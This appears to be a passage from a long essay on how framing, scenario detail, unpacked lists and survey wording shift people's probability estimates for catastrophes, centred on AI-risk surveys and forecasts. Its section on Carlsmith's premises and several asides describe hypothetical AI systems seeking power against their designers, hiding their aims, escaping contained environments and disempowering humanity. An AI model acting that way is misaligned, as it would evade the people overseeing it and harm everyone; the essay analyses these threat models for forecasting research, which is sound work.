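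In Chandran and Menon's third experiment, 153 undergraduates read about heart disease, some with the risk described in terms of "tomorrow" or "a year from now" instead of "every day" or "every year". When the article was about people succumbing to the disease, the "tomorrow" group put their own lifetime risk at 48.0 on average, compared with 36.7 for the "year from now" group. The "tomorrow" group was also more anxious. A person's lifetime risk of heart disease shouldn't depend on which of these dates an article mentions, so this difference looks more like a real effect of distance in time.

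However, the 153 students were split among eight versions of the article, with about 19 in each. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.9 or more. As with the early experiments on abstraction, a significant result from so few people probably exaggerates the true effect, if there is one.

### Risks to oneself, to friends and to humanity

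People usually think they are in less danger than strangers are, a tendency psychologists call unrealistic optimism. In the "every year" version of Chandran and Menon's first experiment, students put their own risk of mononucleosis at 4.9 and an average student's at 21.3. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nearness in general made risks seem greater. Social distance could still have an effect that is masked by the wish to feel safe, but these results mean that a researcher can't make a danger seem more likely just by asking about "you" instead of "people".

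Williams, Rauwolf and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, asked roughly 150 people to judge the COVID risk of activities such as exercising at a gym, imagined either with friends or family or with strangers. The researchers matched the scenarios on the factors that determine how easily the virus spreads. Participants rated the activities as slightly *less* risky with friends and family, at 4.50 out of 7 compared with 4.68. They were also considerably more willing to take part with friends and family, by nearly a full point in the most dangerous scenarios.

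Willingness therefore changed much more than judged risk did. Williams and colleagues explain this through psychological distance, but people also enjoy seeing their friends. Someone may accept a risk to see a friend that they wouldn't accept to see a stranger, even if they know how large it is. The friends here were also possible sources of infection rather than victims, so the study doesn't show how people judge a danger to someone close.

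Optimism about one's own chances makes less sense for extinction, which nobody survives, than for a smaller disaster. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, a careful, healthy person with a well-stocked house could reasonably expect a better-than-average chance of surviving.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied moral judgments about extinction by asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. A large majority thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% dead to everyone dead (Schubert, 2019, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*). The philosopher Derek Parfit had predicted a similar answer, though he thought extinction was uniquely bad.

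The answers were easy to shift. When the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but not from losing everyone, more of them said that the final step was worse. When the researchers specified that survivors would have an extraordinarily long and good future, a clear majority said so. Schubert thinks that people focus on the immediate deaths by default and that small changes can direct their attention to the future.

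This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that people don't think well about extinction, but it is evidence about how bad they think extinction would be, not how likely they think it is. Someone could completely change their mind about how bad extinction would be and still give it a 2% chance. The researchers also did not manipulate distance, and Schubert leaves its role open.

### Bringing climate change closer

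Campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel local, hoping that people will then do more about it. Brügger and colleagues, in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, argue that construal level theory doesn't predict this effect. They think distance changes which considerations people rely on, so whether nearness increases support depends on those considerations.

In two experiments, people were led to think about climate change as either near or distant. Those with a distant focus relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change when judging the risk and deciding whether to support action. Those with a near focus relied more on how afraid they were. Making a flood feel local might therefore increase support among frightened people but do little for calm ones, so average support could barely change.

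The evidence on fear's role is mixed. Brügger and colleagues found the predicted pattern with self-reported fear, but not when they manipulated fear experimentally. People who report more fear may differ in other ways, such as having lived through a flood, and those differences could explain the pattern. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that nearness will shift everyone in the same direction.

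### The As-If Machine

The largest of these experiments on making risks feel near used AI as a tool, but neither of its topics was AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about how a possible event would affect their own lives. A participant answers questions about their circumstances, and the system writes a personal opening. The participant then continues the story, and when they pause, a language model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

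The first study, with 1,007 US adults, was about science funding. One group spent six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. Another read a story that earlier researchers had used to encourage support for science, about a girl whose cancer a new therapy cured. A third used the writing system for an unrelated story, either about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The second study, with 894 people, replaced the funding cuts with a cyberattack on satellites and used a scenario from a NATO workshop as the expert-written story.

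| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The differences are in standard deviations, as *d* is. Ashkinaze and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and had around 300 people or more in every group, so these results are much more trustworthy than those of the small experiments on health risks. They also reproduced the effect on closeness with a different topic.

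The cause of the effect is less clear. In the science study, participants who wrote their own stories imagined being harmed by cuts, while the comparison group read about a success of medical research. One of the two questions about closeness then asked whether participants could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them personally, which the writers had just spent six minutes doing. Personalisation, the topic of the story and the time spent thinking about it may each have contributed.

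The effect on policy attitudes was much less consistent than the effect on closeness. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. In the science study, the effect on attitudes came almost entirely from people who knew little about the topic. But the team also measured attitudes differently, with two questions in the science study and seven in the satellite study. It found little sign that differences between the studies explained the gap, but it did not test the role of settled opinions experimentally.

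Neither study measured perceived probability as a main outcome. A participant could find it easy to imagine losing card payments and navigation in a satellite attack, want the government to spend more on preventing one, and still think an attack very unlikely. These views are consistent, since a severe disaster can be worth preventing even at low odds. The studies also cannot show whether the same pattern would hold for an AI catastrophe. Testing that would require experiments with messages about AI risk.

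Some participants' comments suggest that a risk can feel closer without seeming more probable. One person in the satellite study said the story "made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life". Another thought it was "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint among people who said what hadn't worked. In the science study, the 14-month wait helped some people picture the harm, but others disbelieved that specific detail.

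## How the detail of a scenario changes its judged probability

A future in which the government cuts research grants and patients then wait 14 months for a specialist is less likely than one in which the government cuts the grants, because any added detail could turn out wrong. Yet in many experiments people rate the more detailed version of a scenario as more likely, even when both versions are set in the same year and place.

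### Adding a cause

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability of A, because P(B given A) can't be more than 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company loses control of an AI system this year, and a 30% chance that the system would then knock out a power grid. The chance of both is 3%. Someone who judges two events together to be more likely than one of them commits what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

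In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating, was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Psychological distance is unlikely to explain the difference, since both questions were about the same governments in the same year.

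Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people start from the probability of the effect given the cause, and don't reduce it enough to allow for how unlikely the cause is. A break in relations would have been fairly likely if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, for example, but the invasion itself was unlikely. Another of their experiments suggests that the causal link matters. They asked students whether it was more probable that a Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the man over 55 was a different person, Mr. G., only 29% made the mistake.

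Naming a cause seems to raise an event's judged probability most when the cause is plausible but people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman think the difference was smaller here because anyone imagining a large drop in consumption already thinks of prices. If this carries over to AI, adding "the machines turn on their makers" to a question should raise estimates little, since films have made that the obvious cause. Adding a less familiar cause, such as a company letting its models run their own security checks, might raise them more.

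No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may also have been useful. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion had a good reason to think a break in relations more likely after realising that an invasion was possible. In that case, it is better to raise the answers to the short question than to lower the answers to the long one. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is about as consistent with a forecast of 0.47% as with one of 0.14%.

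Some psychologists doubt that the fallacy is a fundamental flaw in reasoning. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors can disappear when a question asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking about frequencies is natural for heart attacks, since researchers can count how many men in a group have had one, but less natural for an AI catastrophe that would happen at most once.

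### Unpacking an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Unpacking a hypothesis, or splitting it into named parts or routes, tends to increase its support.

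Suppose, using invented figures, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. A researcher then replaces the first description with two routes, "an AI system escapes control" and "terrorists use AI to make a virus". If these have supports of 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 1.5, and the probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If listing ways that humanity could avoid a catastrophe raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 9 to 14, the original 10% falls to 1/15, or 7%. A survey that describes dangers in detail and safety briefly will therefore tend to get higher estimates of catastrophe than one that does the reverse.

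Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by telling 59 physicians at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Physicians with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%, and they gave gastroenteritis 16% rather than 31%.

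In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one outcome for a man who had had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the total should be 100%. When some medical students estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and others estimated his chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%, so people don't simply exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about. The excess appears when a question names one possibility and lumps several others together. A survey that asks separately about five kinds of AI catastrophe could therefore produce a total that is much too high, even if its respondents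 would give sensible answers when asked only whether a catastrophe will happen.

Unpacking doesn't always make estimates worse. The longer list of diagnoses probably reminded some physicians of illnesses they should have considered. But the heart-attack estimates were all higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, and everyone already knew that a patient might live more than ten years. An AI researcher who gives a higher number after reading a list of dangers may have learned of new ones or may only be paying more attention to those they already knew about.

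Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In an experiment reported in *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when it was split into four that together meant the same thing.

### What a list leaves out

Engineers often estimate the risk of a failure with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three branches missing.

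In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that people shown the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". For one of the shortened trees, that category should have grown to 46.8% to account for the missing branches, but it only doubled, and people assigned the rest to the problems still listed. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the subject, but they still didn't adjust enough.

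"All other problems" is an especially important category for AI because the technology is new and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. If a survey listed loss of control, terrorism and war, followed by "anything else", respondents would probably underestimate the chance of dangers the researchers hadn't thought of.

How a list divides the possibilities affects people's judgments more than how much text it contains. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a fault tree had only small effects, while splitting one branch into two made that problem seem more important.

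Splitting a category in two can raise its total judged probability. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that this happens because people begin by giving every category on a list an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. With four categories, each starts at 25%. If the researcher splits one in two, there are five categories, and the two halves start with a combined 40%. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject weakened this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

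AI Impacts has used both a long and a short list of outcomes in its surveys. One question asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. Equal shares would be 20% each. A direct question about extinction has only two possible outcomes, so equal shares would be 50%. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the broadest direct question. Fox and Clemen's account would predict a difference in this direction. But in 2022 the means for the same two questions were 14% and 15.7%. The lists hadn't changed, so something else must explain much of the difference in 2023.

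### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Detail can also lower an estimate if people have to estimate the probability of each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who read the same steps as a story and found each one likely might well guess more than 50%.

A scenario's overall probability is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to its steps. With six steps at 90% each, the overall probability is 53%, and at 70% each it is 12%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious or too alarmed at every step will end up far from the right answer.

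A catastrophe that can happen by several routes is more likely than any one of those routes, because any one is enough to cause it. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 4% chance. The total is 20% if no two can happen together, and 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, if they are independent. Someone who thinks of only two of the routes may say 8%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

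*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, has far more than six steps. The chance that everything in it happens as written is tiny, but this is a weak objection to the worry behind it, because many other sequences of events could end the same way. If the Istanbul experiment is a guide, reading the scenario could still raise the probability people give for AI catastrophe in general. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants for that probability as well as how close the event feels.

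### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will by 2070 cause an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future. He did this by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith gives their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

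| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them unsafe but attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
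| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's own estimate has not stayed at 5%, and in a 2022 update he raised it to more than 10%.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe include a sudden leap in capabilities, or a single AI that comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith's argument requires neither, because many AI systems of similar ability could also leave humans with no power. Leaving these details out rightly makes the conclusion more probable, since it then covers more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

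Critics object that a chain like this makes the risk look too small, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people may judge the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are very hard to control. If they are, there is a 90% chance that some will seek power and an 80% chance that nobody will stop them. If they aren't, these chances are 10% and 20%. Judged on its own, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the correct probability that some AI systems seek power and nobody stops them is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 37%. If an AI system has sought power, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the second step should get 74% rather than 50%.

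Something similar could apply to Carlsmith's later premises. He expects weaker AI systems to give warning signs, such as trying to break out of a contained environment. If a more advanced system still does a trillion dollars of damage, people may have ignored the warnings, or the system may have hidden its aims. Either would make the system harder to stop. But the damage could frighten governments into acting, which would make the next premise less likely. Taking the earlier premises seriously can therefore either raise or lower a forecast.

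The other reason is that people may avoid extreme numbers. If six steps should each get 99%, the correct total is 94%, but a forecaster who gives each step 90% will get 53%. Avoiding extremes can also inflate the estimate, since giving 5% to a step that should get 0.1% makes the total 50 times too high.

Some critics also think the chain should list the steps needed for survival rather than catastrophe. If humanity needs six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of catastrophe is 74%. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example, but now they make catastrophe look likely. The arithmetic can't show which version is better, because that depends on whether humanity would be safe unless several things went wrong, or in danger unless several things went right.

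In an online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things must be true. He also added an appendix with fewer premises and with versions that argue for and against a catastrophe. He grants that this doesn't solve every problem, since a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. There is also no single correct way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A forecaster who gives that claim 80% and keeps every other probability the same will get a lower total just because the argument was divided differently.

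The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. This gap could appear even if every superforecaster had multiplied correctly, so it is weaker support for the critics than it seems. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. A better test is to compare each person's multiplied figure with the one they would have given outright. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the two differed.

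A very small product has another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the six premises miss something important, and a 3% chance of catastrophe if they do. The superforecasters' 0.2% would more than double, to 0.48%, while Carlsmith's 5% would fall slightly, to 4.8%. As Ord and colleagues say, this correction matters mainly when the calculated risk is very low. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of each step and gets one in a million should probably worry more about what they left out than about the exact number for each step.

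### Three questions about extinction

The answers to AI Impacts' three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment show what happens when a question about AI names a cause.

| What causes it, and any time limit | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
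| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The time limit lowered the mean slightly, as it should. But the question about control had a median twice as high as the first question's, even though it covers only some of the cases that the first question covers.

The medians make this difference look larger than it is. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small change in their answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must be for the control question, the only one with a median of 10%. If two in every hundred of its respondents had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

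The means are more informative, and they differ by 3.2 percentage points. The spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report implies a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.5 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small (*d* of about 0.13). In 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question, the medians were the same and the means differed by 4.8 points.

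Naming loss of control may have made extinction easier to imagine, just as naming Poland may have made a diplomatic break easier to imagine. The effect was much smaller than in the Istanbul study, perhaps because AI researchers already think of loss of control when someone mentions extinction.

But some respondents may have read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a fact about the future rather than something that may or may not happen. They would then have estimated the chance of extinction *if* humans can't control AI, which could reasonably be higher than the chance of extinction from AI overall. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for mistakes that people admit to once someone explains them. People who misread a question tend to say they knew the right answer all along. No respondent saw more than one of the three questions, so the survey can't distinguish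 a fallacy from a misreading.

AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, which is a fair summary because it holds for all three questions. It is harder to say whether 5% or 10% is the better figure for the broad question. If the researchers who answered the question about loss of control were right, the others' estimates were too low, perhaps because they didn't think enough about that possibility.

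### Extinction and disempowerment together

All three questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which AI Impacts added to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers therefore don't show how likely researchers think literal extinction is. It sees some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes.

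Respondents also have to make a moral judgment to interpret the word "similarly". Two researchers might both expect a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that AI systems permanently run the world while humans live in comfort. One answers 10% because she thinks the second outcome is about as bad as extinction, while the other answers 1% because he thinks it is much less bad. The survey would record a tenfold disagreement about risk, although the two researchers disagree about what makes a human future worthwhile.

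Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to the premise that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median was 40%. He regards this premise as largely a matter of ethics. At 40%, it lowers the superforecasters' overall estimate by more than half.

Asking about the two outcomes separately would avoid some of this confusion, but support theory predicts that the two answers would add up to more than the answer to the combined question. AI Impacts suggests that the outcomes may also bring different causes to mind. A researcher might associate extinction with an engineered virus, and disempowerment with companies and governments gradually handing decisions to machines. Respondents to the combined question decide for themselves which of these to picture.

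The AI Impacts survey's results are also hard to compare with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eight billion people living permanently under AI rule might count as a catastrophe in the survey, but not as extinction in the tournament, where the population would have to fall below 5,000.

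## How time horizons and date questions change forecasts

The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 depends partly on the chance that advanced AI exists by then. Rewording a survey question can shift researchers' forecasts of its arrival by decades, even if the meaning stays the same.

### One curve, two formats

Let T be the time at which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. A person's beliefs about T form a cumulative curve,

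F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

where F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived by time t. The curve can never fall. The fixed-years format picks times and asks how high the curve is at each one. The fixed-probabilities format picks heights and asks when the curve reaches them. A hiker can similarly look up how high a path is after five kilometres, or how far along it reaches 1,000 metres, and the hill is the same.

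Surveys can ask how likely an event is by a given year, or by what year it will reach a given probability. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call these formats logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the probability curve. But the formats gave different results for every prediction question in their 2016 survey of 352 researchers, as they had in pilot studies. The difference appeared again in the 2022 survey, which Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and in the 2023 survey.

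| Survey | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 46 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 |

The two formats gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart in both surveys. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, highlights as a main result. The formats didn't cause the shift, since from 2022 to 2023 the date moved 11 years earlier in each, from 2051 to 2040 in one and from 2068 to 2057 in the other. A survey that keeps the same format can therefore still track changes in researchers' opinions.

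### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, which is often used to model waiting times, to each respondent's answers. It chose the distribution's two parameters to minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three probabilities. It then averaged the respondents' fitted probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

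Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%. Their average forecast is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. Averaging the years would be worse. In 2023, the median answer for the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 20, but the mean was 1,310 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, though, and when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed. Using the median instead of the mean made more difference, lowering the probabilities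 for early dates and raising them for late ones. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement.

The difference between the formats is also plain in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve.

| Format | Median answers about HLMI, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |

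Both rows include a figure for 20 years, which is 30% in one format and 50% in the other.

### Why the formats might disagree

One possible reason is that people who think the event may never happen can't answer accurately in the fixed-probabilities format. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will be able to perceive and feel. On average, the researchers gave a 29% chance that this will never happen. For someone who believes that, the probability that it happens by a given year never rises above 71%, so no year is the right answer for 90%. The format didn't let respondents answer "never", and Dreksler's team suspects that this made some of the dates too early.

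The raw answers fit this suspicion. Researchers given fixed dates gave a median probability of 70% for 2100, while those given fixed probabilities gave 2100 as the median year for reaching 90%. But after fitting curves to everyone's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in when respondents reached a 50% probability. The effect that AI Impacts keeps finding may therefore not extend to every question about future AI.

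The missing "never" option also can't explain all of the gap for HLMI. It should affect the 90% estimates most and the 10% estimates hardly at all, but the median respondent put a 10% chance at 5 years in one format and 10 years in the other. Asking when something will happen may also encourage people to assume it will, while asking how likely it is may remind them that it might not. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI forecasts.

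Research on other subjects gives some support to the fixed-probabilities format, which psychologists also call the quantile format. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. Everyone used both formats at different times, giving values that matched fixed probabilities in the quantile format and probabilities for fixed ranges of values in the probability format. People who did well in the first survey tended to do well in the last one, and the correlation was higher for the quantile format (0.58) than for the probability format (0.26).

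This shows that the quantile format is better at identifying good forecasters, but not that quantile forecasts are closer to the truth on average, since forecasts can rank people consistently and still be ten years too early. Zhu and colleagues also found that some people misunderstood the format and gave values that went down as the probabilities went up. Their questions resolved soon enough to score, so the results may be a poor guide to questions about the 2040s. AI Impacts' practice of giving both formats equal weight still seems reasonable, provided it also publishes the results for each format separately.

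### Every task and every occupation

A larger gap appears between two questions that seem to describe almost the same achievement. HLMI is about tasks, whereas full automation of labour requires that someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. If anything, full automation should come first, since some tasks aren't part of any job.

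| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that full automation would come 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The raw answers show a similar gap. When researchers were asked how likely each was within a fixed number of years, the median answer was 50% within 40 years for HLMI, but only 10% within 50 years for full automation.

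Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they offer several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". But respondents would have to think disruption very likely for this to explain the whole gap. In the 2023 results, full automation has a 20% chance of arriving by 2051, while HLMI has a chance of more than 50%. If respondents expected the two to arrive together in the absence of disruption, they must have seen at least a 60% chance that some disaster would prevent automation before 2051, and probably few of them did.

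Another explanation is that respondents imagined robots doing physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks. The survey has some evidence against this. When asked to name one of the last jobs machines would take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), and neither field is known for physical labor.

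Respondents may also have thought about when employers would actually replace people, although both questions included an instruction to consider only feasibility. This explanation seems more plausible, because an occupation, unlike a task, brings to mind licences, unions and customers who want to deal with a person.

The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question did not follow any such questions. Support theory would predict later dates from people who have just listed obstacles. A simple test would be to ask some respondents about full automation without the list of jobs.

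Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 50% chance of automation by 2073. But that date is a compromise between two groups of very different answers. In the combined data, a quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

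### More recent forecasts

The 2023 dates are now more useful as evidence about the effects of wording than as forecasts. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer dates from its monthly panel, LEAP, collected in April and May 2026. To avoid the problem with "never", panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then said when this would happen if it does. AGI here means AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all economically useful non-physical work,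 at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

An expert who gives both median answers thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, though the two answers are easy to misread as 50%. The same calculation with the experts' later date, a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives at all, gives 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

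Even these forecasts may be too slow. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their milestone is narrower than the panel's, but that can't explain most of the gap of more than 20 years between the two forecasts.

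### Turning extinction forecasts into yearly risks

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of extinction from AI by three dates. The median AI expert gave 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38% for the same dates.

Since totals like these can't fall, it is more informative to convert them into an average yearly risk for each period. If F(a) and F(b) are the probabilities of extinction by years a and b, the average yearly risk between them, for a humanity that has survived to year a, is

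h = 1 − [(1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a))]^(1/(b − a))

The experts' forecasts give a 99.98% chance of avoiding extinction from AI up to the end of 2030, about eight years after the tournament ended in late 2022, and a 98.9% chance up to the end of 2050. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.9892, and the twentieth root of that is about 0.99946, so the average risk from 2031 to 2050 is about 0.054% a year.

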